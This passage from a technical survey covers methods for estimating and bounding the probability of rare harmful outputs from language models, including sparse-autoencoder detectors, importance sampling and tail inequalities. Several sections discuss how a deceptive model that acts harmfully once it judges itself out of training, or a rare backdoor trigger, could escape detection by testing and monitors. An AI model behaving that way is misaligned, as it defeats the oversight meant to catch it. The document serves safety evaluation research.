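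On short texts, the differences can have other causes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling methods on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean of all tokens. By the last token, the model has already combined information from the whole text, though this can also fail. *LongGuard* (2026) found that in language models used as safety classifiers, attention to a harmful passage falls as the harmless text around it grows. Repeating the harmful passage throughout the text eliminated this loss of attention.

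These experiments compare tokens, so they show how evidence is spread across a text, not how many features carry it at one token. A max-pooled probe can still detect a combination of small deviations in many features within a single token, because each token's score combines many activations. But it has to learn the weights from examples, and there are none for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

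### Enumerative safety

Some interpretability researchers hope to do without examples of the failure by listing every feature in a model and checking whether any is dangerous, an approach called enumerative safety. Olah (2023) argues in *Interpretability Dreams* that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover inputs nobody has tested, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance over a distribution. There are far too many possible inputs to check, but a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over". He calls the idea vague and highly speculative. He and his colleagues sketched it more fully in their 2022 paper on toy models of superposition, where they hoped such a list would also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

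The argument requires that a model's features produce its behaviour, that researchers can find all the features and recognise the dangerous ones, and that every dangerous output depends on at least one feature that looks dangerous.

No one has shown that a list of recovered features is complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no general theorem establishes that the features researchers recover are a model's unique and complete set. Failing to find a feature does not prove that it is absent, since the autoencoder may be too small or trained on the wrong layer or data. Rare features are the hardest to find and the most important here. A feature that fires on one token in a billion would appear about ten times in ten billion tokens of training data, which is probably too few for an autoencoder to learn it.

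Recognising dangerous features is also difficult at this scale. If researchers tested each of the 2.1 million features in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o autoencoder for a link to harmful behaviour at the 1% level, about 21,000 would appear linked by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that the usual ways of validating features do not control such false discoveries. A maximum test can handle this many features, because its threshold rises only from 4.3 for 10,000 readings to 5.4 for 2.1 million. Explaining each feature is more expensive, and Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the cost of detailed explanations as prohibitive in *Safe-SAIL*.

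If harmful outputs come from single big jumps, a complete list of features is very useful. It includes the feature responsible, whose effect on the output is large enough to notice, and a monitor can watch that feature with a maximum test. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports candidate features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to dangerous subjects and change the model's output accordingly, though it stresses that this does not show that any of them is useful for safety.

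The method can miss a conspiracy of many small deviations even if the list is complete. Suppose the margin of a harmful reply averages −20, and 500 harmless features, such as ones for fiction, politeness or technical vocabulary, each add an independent normal amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The margin rises above zero about four times in a million. In those cases, each feature's contribution is on average only about a fifth of a standard deviation above its mean. Someone checking the list would find 500 harmless features firing at ordinary strengths.

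Checking every combination of features is impractical, because 2.1 million features form about 2 trillion pairs and far more groups of three or more. If the harmful output is known in advance, its margin already adds up the contributions with the right weights. But the margin can be used to detect the conspiracy only on an input where it occurs, and the features were listed to rule it out beforehand.

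Defenders of the approach look for more than the absence of bad features. According to the 2022 paper, any model that represents the world well will probably have features for unpleasant behaviour. The paper suggests testing more subtle claims, such as that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). Such a test checks the connections between features instead of whether the features are present, but it still starts from features someone has recognised as deceptive.

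Olah also expects features to be organised into families, which researchers could study together instead of one at a time. If the features in a family rise together, their small increases become a single jump in the family as a whole. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) cites evidence that groups of autoencoder features can jointly represent structure that no single feature represents. Grouping would not help detect small shifts in hundreds of unrelated features.

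### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

In 2025 several teams tested whether sparse autoencoders improve detection in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes, and the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on them.

Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. Sparse autoencoders also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

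A linear probe is a sum test with learned weights, and it can use every direction in the activations. A probe that uses only a few autoencoder features is closer to a maximum test. The autoencoder probe may do worse because the evidence of harmful intent is spread over many features, or because the autoencoder, whose reconstructions are imperfect, discarded some of that evidence. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

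Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that the negative results concern only the first use. Enumerative safety depends on discovery, so autoencoders' poor performance against probes with labelled examples does not refute it. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga responds to a different criticism, that automatic explanations of features seem to work as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. agarriga attributes this more to the explanation methods than to the autoencoders, and expects these methods to improve as AI writes more specific descriptions.

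Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team now favours work whose value it can test on today's models, using measurable tasks linked to safety goals. Such tasks need examples of the behaviour or a good stand-in for it, and researchers seldom have either for rare failures.

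## Estimating the probability of an output too rare to sample

A developer who has no example of a failure can still try to estimate how often it would happen. Counting observed failures would give an estimate of zero, so every method relies on an assumption about how the failure arises. Some of these assumptions suit failures that come from many small deviations, and others suit failures that come from a single big jump.

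### Importance sampling in the two regimes

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event under a distribution *p* by sampling from another distribution *q* under which the event is common. Each sample *x* in which the event occurs counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and every other sample counts as 0. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate for any *q* that can produce every version of the event, but its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of *q*.

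Exponential tilting gives a very good *q* for a conspiracy. In the example with 100 standard normal terms, the total exceeds 50 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating this to within about 10% by direct sampling takes about 350 million sets of terms. If we raise the mean of every term to 0.5, the total exceeds 50 in half of the sets, and about 570 sets give the same accuracy.

For the 100 Pareto terms there is no tilted distribution to draw from, since their moment generating function is infinite. A method that suits them assumes the single jump from the start. Each of the 100 terms is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that the total exceeds 250 is 100 times the probability that it does so with the last term as the largest. We can draw the other 99 terms from their ordinary distribution and calculate the rest exactly:

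100 × P(X > max(M, 250 − S))

where *S* is the sum of the 99 terms and *M* the largest of them. If they sum to 148.5 and the largest is 5, the result is 100 × 101.5⁻³, or 9.6 × 10⁻⁵. The 99 terms seldom stray far from their usual total, so about a dozen draws are enough for an accuracy of 10%, where direct sampling would need about a million.

The same formula would be nearly useless for the normal terms, because the other 99 terms also have to be unusually high. In an ordinary draw they are not, so the formula would almost always give far too low a probability.

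A language model's inputs come from a finite set of tokens, so its logits are bounded for inputs of a fixed length. The moment generating function is therefore always finite, and tilting is always possible in principle. But the estimate can be wrong if the tilt follows one route to the event and misses a more likely one. In the earlier example, a feature present on one input in 100,000 causes most totals above 50. Someone who doesn't know about the feature and raises only the normal terms would probably never see it in 1,000 draws. Their estimate would be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 18 times too low, and the importance weights would look the same as if the feature didn't exist.

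### Four estimators on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared four estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of input, including random English words, hexadecimal strings and fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently so that the probability of any input was easy to calculate. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They then chose at most 256 target tokens for each model and kind of input, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimator about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

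Two of the estimators tilt the input distribution. The simpler one scores every possible token at every position by its average linear effect on the target's logit, then multiplies the token's probability by e^(score/T), where *T* is a temperature that sets the strength of the tilt. The positions stay independent, so this tilts a sum of independent contributions from the input tokens.

The other method tilts the probability of the whole input by e^(logit/T). This allows for interactions between tokens, as when the target's logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same. The method can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its tilted probability.

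The remaining two estimators do not need an input that produces the target. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and uses it to estimate the probability that the gap closes. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations into two parts and recombines them.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where *p* is now the true probability and *q* the estimate. The loss depends only on the ratio p/q, and it is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Because the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, they first adjusted each method's estimates using a simple curve fitted to the true probabilities. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input, with the best single guess for all targets as a baseline.

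| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Tilting each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Tilting the whole input | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal fit is barely better than a constant, but the rare outputs could still be conspiracies. A conspiracy can be far from normal in its tail, as the sum of the 100 exponential terms was. The fit could also be poor because the gap to the strongest rival is not a single sum.

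Comparing the two tilting methods reveals more about how the outputs arise. Tilting each token separately does best in the one-layer model and gets steadily worse as layers are added, while tilting the whole input does not. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and more sensitive to interactions between tokens. The methods differ most on prompts that list letters with matching words, such as "A for American R for Return", and end with a letter whose word the model has to supply. On these prompts in the four-layer model, tilting the whole input had a loss of 0.55, and tilting each token had a loss of 2.30. The answer presumably depends on a particular word appearing next to a particular letter, which a score that adds up separate tokens cannot represent. On random Spanish tokens, which have less to match up, tilting each token had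 the lower loss, 1.66 compared with 2.19.

### Why an even split helps

Quadratic logit decomposition first whitens the final activations, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. It then finds the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output the target. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely way to produce the target. The method splits each activation vector into a component *a* along this shortest vector and a remainder *b*, then pairs every *a* with every *b*. This gives n² combinations from *n* inputs, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target.

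Wu and Hilton use a simplified case to show why *a* and *b* should contribute equally. Suppose each is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model outputs the target when *a* > 10, which has a probability *p* of about 10⁻²³. Pairing doesn't help here, because one of the original inputs must already have an *a* above 10, and finding one takes about 1/*p* inputs.

If the condition is a + b > 14.1 instead, the event is just as rare, but an *a* of 7.1 from one input and a *b* of 7.1 from another are enough to meet it. Each has a probability of roughly √p, so the method needs only about p^(−1/2) inputs, or around 10¹². An uneven condition such as a + 2b > 22.4 requires a number of inputs in between. The largest of *n* normal values is about √(2 ln n), so the largest *a* plus twice the largest *b* is about 3√(2 ln n), which reaches 22.4 when ln n is about 28. Since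 ln(1/p) is about 50, the method needs about p^(−5/9) inputs.

With the experiment's budget, the largest of 65,536 normal values is about 4.3. Without pairing, the method could reach events of 4.3 standard deviations, which have a probability of about 10⁻⁵. With an even split, it could reach 8.6/√2, or 6.1 standard deviations, and a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. These probabilities are close to the ends of the range that Wu and Hilton tested. The gain comes entirely from replacing one extreme deviation with two moderate ones, so the method suits outputs that arise from two deviations together. If a single feature along the chosen direction decides the output, the method does no better than counting.

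In practice, *a* has one dimension and *b* has 511, so *b* would have nearly all the influence for most choices of direction, and the method has to find an unusually important one. An uneven split alone would matter less with more samples. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more inputs, it improved but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling. They conclude that the method is limited by its assumption that *a* and *b* are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, which implies independence for normal activations but not in general.

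### Heavy tails in the activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests a method that samples activations instead of texts, using the same models and targets. The method starts with 2,000 activation vectors and calculates the target's margin for each. It sets a level that 40% of them exceed, discards the rest, and copies the remaining vectors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each vector by many small random steps that may not take it below the level. It repeats this with higher levels until the level reaches a margin of zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

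The random steps must follow some distribution of activations, called the prior, which determines how likely extreme activations are. Parulekar and Liu gave each whitened coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has a tail that falls as t⁻⁵. They also tried normal priors, which had a median loss 5.12 times as high as the Student-t priors in matched comparisons. These comparisons used targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so the difference was already large at probabilities that ordinary sampling can reach.

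They also varied how heavy the prior's tail was, using 12 targets for each of three kinds of input in the two-layer model. On hexadecimal strings, the hardest inputs, the normal prior gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the targets. That share fell as the tail got heavier, to 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and 0% with three. The prior made little difference on the other two kinds of input.

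When independent coordinates have power-law tails, a large enough total most likely comes from a single extreme coordinate. If the score weighs all 512 coordinates equally and we ignore layer normalisation, the formulas for power-law sums imply that one jump becomes more likely than many small deviations once the output's probability falls below roughly 10⁻⁷, which is well inside the range of the targets. So the better fit of the Student-t prior seems to be evidence for single big jumps.

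But a second comparison in the paper weakens this reading. On hexadecimal strings, a Student-t prior in which all the coordinates share one random scale, and so become large together, reduced severe underestimates from one target in 12 to none. That improvement is too small to distinguish the effect of one extreme coordinate from that of a shared scale.

### Rankings that depend on the loss

Parulekar and Liu also argue that the usual loss gives a misleading comparison. It can score estimates of zero only by using a fitted curve, and fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a parameter that sets how much more it penalizes an underestimate than an equally large overestimate. At one setting it penalizes both equally, and at another it is almost identical to the Itakura–Saito loss. The table compares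 their splitting method with quadratic logit decomposition at both settings.

| Layers | Decomposition, equal penalties | Splitting, equal penalties | Decomposition, underestimates cost more | Splitting, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, the splitting method scores better, though only slightly in the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalised more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition scores better in all three models. Its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest targets, so the heavier penalty affects it less. The splitting method's estimates are centred closer to the true values but vary more, with the standard deviation of the error across targets reaching 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.8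 for the decomposition.

The two importance samplers did best in the earlier comparison but came last with equal penalties. Their losses in the four-layer model were 380 and 707. They often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, which the fitted curve had hidden.

None of these rankings is very firm. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the reference estimate of its probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the noisiest targets, splitting no longer beat the decomposition everywhere with equal penalties, although it still led among the rarest remaining targets. Splitting is also slow, taking 408 seconds per target in the two-layer model compared with 1.3 seconds for the decomposition, and it may find activations that no text can produce.

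A developer looking for catastrophic failures would probably accept a method that errs on the high side. The decomposition tends to do so for these models and targets, but nothing in the method guarantees it. If the two parts tended to be extreme together, treating them as independent would give an estimate that was too low.

### Calculating probabilities from the weights

We can avoid sampling altogether if we know the input distribution and can follow it through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for simple feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the earlier paper.) They describe the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order are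 the covariances, and the third-order measure skew. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order onwards are zero. They calculate each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's and drop those above a chosen order.

The cumulant method was tested on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The last nonlinear step was replaced with a check of whether the value exceeded 3, and the method estimated how often it did. Keeping cumulants up to the third order took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Direct sampling with that many samples is worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below 1/5,695. The cumulant method still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. It outperformed every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

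One alternative fitted a normal distribution to sampled values, like the normal fit to the logit gap, and did worse. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples and came second. The skew of the distribution therefore matters a great deal this far into the tail, and calculating it from the weights was more accurate than estimating it from samples.

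The method works because a unit in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, none of which dominates, so its distribution is close to normal and a few corrections are enough. The method suits outputs caused by many small deviations, but it can almost completely miss the effect of a single big jump. In the earlier example, the rare feature that adds 50 raises the variance of the total from 100 to 100.025 and its skewness from 0 to 0.00125. These changes would raise an estimate based on the first three cumulants by about 3%, while the true probability rises by a factor of about 18.

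Wide random networks are unlikely to contain such a feature, but training can create one. Wu and colleagues prove their guarantees only for networks with random weights, a fixed depth and a growing width. The method already loses its advantage in some of their deeper networks. They suggest extending it to trained networks by treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. They expect that finding the structured part would require the training history. They leave this to future work, along with inputs from real data instead of a formula.

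### The presumption of independence

Several of these methods rely on the presumption of independence, a rule that Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2022. The rule is to treat quantities as independent until there is a specific reason to think they are not, and then to correct for that reason. It can give a good estimate even when a search has no chance of finding an example. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular code, but treating the bits as independent coin flips gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, which is very likely correct.

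The risk is an unknown common cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, written by the nonprofit where both of the Wus worked on these estimators, gives an example. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 specific directions at once, and for each direction there is a feature that makes it too large and is active with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

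(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

which is never, for practical purposes. Now suppose that one situation, which occurs once in a million inputs, activates all 20 features. The probability of a catastrophe is then at least 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times higher.

The shared cause is almost undetectable from features considered one or two at a time. It raises the rate of each from 1% to 1.0001%, and the correlation between any two is about 0.0001. The cause doesn't have to be strong. If one input in 1,000 puts the model in a state where each feature is active half the time, the probability of all 20 being active is about 0.001 × 2⁻²⁰, or 10⁻⁹, while the rate of each feature rises only to 1.05%.

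The version with independent features is a conspiracy of 20 unlikely events, while the version with a shared cause is a single big jump in that cause. The Alignment Research Center is most concerned about a case of the second kind, a model that behaves well in training and deliberately does harm when it judges that it is no longer in training. Catastrophic actions are complicated, it argues, so a well-meaning model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model would have a much higher rate because it sometimes decides to act that way, and that decision would set many features at once. Even an inaccurate estimate would therefore be good enough if it revealed that some condition leads the model to act catastrophically on purpose.

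The weak point is finding that condition. The Alignment Research Center sketches two ways to follow activations through a network layer by layer. The first approximates each layer's activations by a normal distribution, which keeps the covariances but would hardly be affected by a correlation of 0.0001. The second describes each layer as a sum of independent features, like a sparse autoencoder, but learns those features by calculation instead of from samples, so very rare events could in principle influence them. However, the usual training objective measures average fit. A feature for "lethality" might be essential for estimating the probability of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical activations, so this objective might leave it out. The proposal leaves the choice of a better objective open.

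A sceptic could fairly say that an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ then shows only that nobody has found a common cause, and that the size of the exponent adds no information. The best answer is that any cause inside the network must have some basis in its weights, so a method that examines the weights could find it even if no sample ever triggered it. Wu and colleagues repeat a conjecture that goes much further. They suggest that any estimate obtained by sampling can be obtained at least as efficiently by reasoning about the network's structure, given the history of its training. They call this bold, since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Their evidence so far comes from random networks, which have no learned structure.

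### Steering a model towards the failure

The estimators so far concern inputs that make the model produce a given token with certainty. Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, but to estimate the probability that a sampled reply to a fixed request is harmful. Parulekar and Liu say the method steers the model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples replies from it, and weights each reply to account for its probability under the original model. The method needs far fewer samples than drawing directly from the original model.

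Steering takes the place of a tilt, and like a tilt it assumes that harmful replies arise in a particular way. If the original model's harmful replies usually arise differently from the steered model's, the steered samples will seldom include the replies that make up most of the probability, and the estimate will usually be too low. The earlier experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason for concern, since the features that best produced misalignment did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned models.

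Longer replies also make the weights more uneven, because the logarithm of a reply's weight is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the terms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 200 tokens, the logarithm then has a variance of 2, and the weights are uneven but usable. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the variance is 18, and an equally accurate estimate needs about ten million times as many replies. A good steering direction therefore has to make harmful replies common while changing the probabilities of individual tokens very little. Dorman and colleagues avoided this problem by tilting whole completions, but they had to rewrite texts repeatedly.

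### Forecasting from the largest observed values

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. From these measurements, they forecast the largest such probability among many more queries than they tested. Their method requires no account of the contributions.

The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many independent draws the way the central limit theorem describes their sum. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls exponentially. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail. The score that one query in *n* exceeds then rises linearly with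 the logarithm of *n*. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Making the query ten times rarer has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold step shrinks it by another third, one query in 10,000 would have a probability above about 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. A test in which even the worst query almost never elicits the output can therefore predict that some query in a large deployment will elicit it several percent of the time.

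They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts from the line fitted to the top ten scores were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, and those from the normal distribution by 2.4. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

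The difference was much larger for forecasts of the fraction of queries that would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, such as 50%. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for the top-ten fit and 3.7 for the normal fit. A small error in the predicted elicitation probabilities of the most extreme queries becomes a large error in the predicted fraction of queries that exceed a given probability.

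Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the amount of training rises. The analogy is loose, and the better evidence is that the forecasts worked at up to 1,000 times the size of the test. In a separate experiment on automated attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

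The forecasts don't depend on whether one contribution or many produced the high scores, as long as the same mechanism produces the higher scores in deployment. But if the ten highest scores come from many small deviations and the worst failures come from a rare feature, the fitted line describes the wrong mechanism. For example, if a backdoor's trigger appears in one query in ten million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, so the ten highest scores would almost certainly not reflect it. At a billion queries a day, the trigger would appear about 100 times a day.

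## What can be guaranteed, and what survives a change of inputs

An estimate can be far too low, so a developer may prefer an upper bound, a figure that the true probability has only a small, known chance of exceeding.

### What clean tests prove

The simplest bound on the failure rate holds whether failures come from many small deviations, single big jumps or both. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability of no failures in *N* independent trials is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). When *p* is 3/N, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. After *N* trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

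If a model produces no failures in a million trials, its failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show that the rate is less than one a day.

Breaking a harmful outcome into steps can give a much tighter upper bound on its probability. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. Testers start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and record whether it passes. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails ten trials at each. Forty failed trials of the whole task would put the agent's chance of success below 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. The forty milestone trials put the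 chance of passing all four in a row below 0.088⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁵, because the probabilities multiply.

On the same record, if each failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at a milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10 attempts.

The multiplication is valid only if nothing in the agent's history makes success more likely than it was in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden condition that holds with probability *r* and lets the agent pass every milestone. The probability of passing two milestones is then *r*, not *r*², just as a shared cause invalidated the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ in the previous section. The tests also cannot show that the prepared states resemble those the agent reaches in use.

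### Adding the two routes together

For independent light-tailed contributions, the Chernoff bound behind Cramér's theorem is already a guarantee, but it requires the moment generating function. Hoeffding's inequality requires only limits on each term. If the terms are independent and term *i* always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, then

P(S − E[S] ≥ x) ≤ exp(−2x² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

If 100 terms have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1, the probability that they sum to at least 50 is at most e^(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. This is the same as the Chernoff bound for the 100 standard normal terms.

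Adding the feature that contributes 50 on one input in 100,000 raises the sum of the squared ranges from 400 to 2,900 and Hoeffding's bound to 18%. The bound depends on how large a term can be, but not on how rarely it is large.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The total can reach 50 only if the feature fires or the other 100 terms reach 50 without it. The probability of reaching 50 is therefore at most 10⁻⁵ + 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

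Fuc and Nagaev (1971), in *Probability inequalities for sums of independent random variables*, proved what is now called the Fuk–Nagaev inequality by splitting the event in this way for every term at once. A cut-off *y* separates jumps from ordinary variation. Either some term exceeds *y*, which a union bound covers, or the total is large although no term exceeds *y*. In the second case the terms are bounded above, so the argument behind the Chernoff bound works even for heavy tails.

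Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, give a convenient formula for the part without jumps. With it, the bound for *n* independent terms with the same distribution, mean zero and variance σ² is

P(Sₙ ≥ x) ≤ n P(X > y) + [e / (1 + xy/(nσ²))]^(x/y)

where e is 2.718. (Their own version uses only the variance below the cut-off, which is slightly smaller.)

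In the earlier example of 100 Pareto terms with P(X > t) = t⁻³, the threshold of 250 exceeds the mean total of 150 by x = 100, and nσ² is 75. The table gives the cut-off as a distance from each term's mean of 1.5.

| Cut-off | Some term exceeds it | Large total without such a term | Bound on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.066 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.066 |
| 42 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

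A low cut-off counts many moderate jumps that would not produce the total, while a high one leaves large terms in the part the Chernoff argument has to cover. The best cut-off is about 42, where the bound is roughly 19 times the true probability of 10⁻⁴. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 0.0075, about 75 times the true probability. The Fuk–Nagaev bound's advantage grows with the excess. At an excess of 1,000, the best Fuk–Nagaev bound is about 10 times the true probability and Chebyshev's is about 750 times.

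For some distributions, the probability itself is close to the sum of the two routes' contributions. Berger and colleagues cite a theorem of Nagaev's for power-law tails with exponent above 2, under a mild condition on the other tail. As *n* grows, the probability of an excess *x* of at least √n approaches the normal approximation plus n P(X > x). Both terms matter near the changeover between the regimes.

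The general inequality is awkward to use because it leaves many choices open. *Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and de la Pena, 2020) simplifies it for terms with finite variance, and sets the cut-off equal to the excess when the excess is large. Some versions, such as one in a talk by Minsker (2025), also contain unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to certify a numerical bound. *About the constants in the Fuk-Nagaev inequalities* (Rio, 2017) derives efficient values for these constants.

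### What we would need to know about a network

An upper bound avoids one difficulty with the margin. The target has to beat every rival, so its probability is at most the probability that it beats one rival chosen in advance, and that second probability depends on an ordinary sum.

For the earlier margin with mean −20 and 500 harmless features, the Chernoff bound is e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 12 times the true probability. But if every pair of features had a correlation of 0.01, the true probability would be 3.4%.

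Some bounds allow certain kinds of dependence between terms. *Some deviation inequalities for sums of negatively associated random variables* (2020) covers terms that, roughly, tend to offset one another. *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* (2025) covers martingales, in which each new term has mean zero given the earlier ones. This might suit text generated token by token, if we subtract from each step's contribution its average given the text so far. The subtracted averages would still need their own bound, and a common cause that raises many contributions together would show up in them.

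The list of contributions must also be complete. If a method leaves a remainder, as He and colleagues' does, a bound has to treat it as another term with its own tail, and any rare feature missing from the list would be hidden in that remainder.

Knowing the tail shapes is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because the probability that some term exceeds the cut-off is itself the probability of a rare event. If no term exceeds it on *N* test inputs, the 3/N rule can bound this part of the Fuk–Nagaev bound no lower than 3/N. The inequality can therefore give a tighter bound than plain testing only if something besides samples limits the tails of the individual terms.

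A network's design sets some limits. Layer normalisation, for example, caps the size of every entry in a vector, at 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Entries are typically about 1 in size, but Hoeffding's inequality uses the cap, which makes the exponent 4,096 times smaller than if every entry stayed between −1 and 1. A useful guarantee would need much tighter limits, derived from the weights.

### When the inputs change

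All these bounds assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If every kind of input becomes at most *c* times as common, every output becomes at most *c* times as likely, and the bound of 3/N becomes 3c/N. Choosing the best of *n* sampled replies likewise raises the probability of any reply at most *n*-fold, so a reply with a probability of one in a billion would have a probability of at most 16 in a billion when choosing the best of 16.

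The two regimes are sensitive to different changes. If the mean of every term rises by a tenth of its standard deviation, the chance that the 100 normal terms total at least 50 rises about 110-fold, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the chance that the 100 Pareto terms total more than 250 rises by only about 30%. But if a single rare feature causes the failures, their rate grows in proportion to how often that feature appears, and a new group of users could make the feature 1,000 times as common.

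A limit on every probability ratio is a strong requirement. A weaker one is a limit on the relative entropy of a new distribution *P* from the original *Q*, which machine-learning researchers usually call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average under *P* of log(P/Q), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns a limit on KL divergence into a limit on averages. For any quantity *X* and any positive λ,

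E_P[X] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(λX)]) / λ

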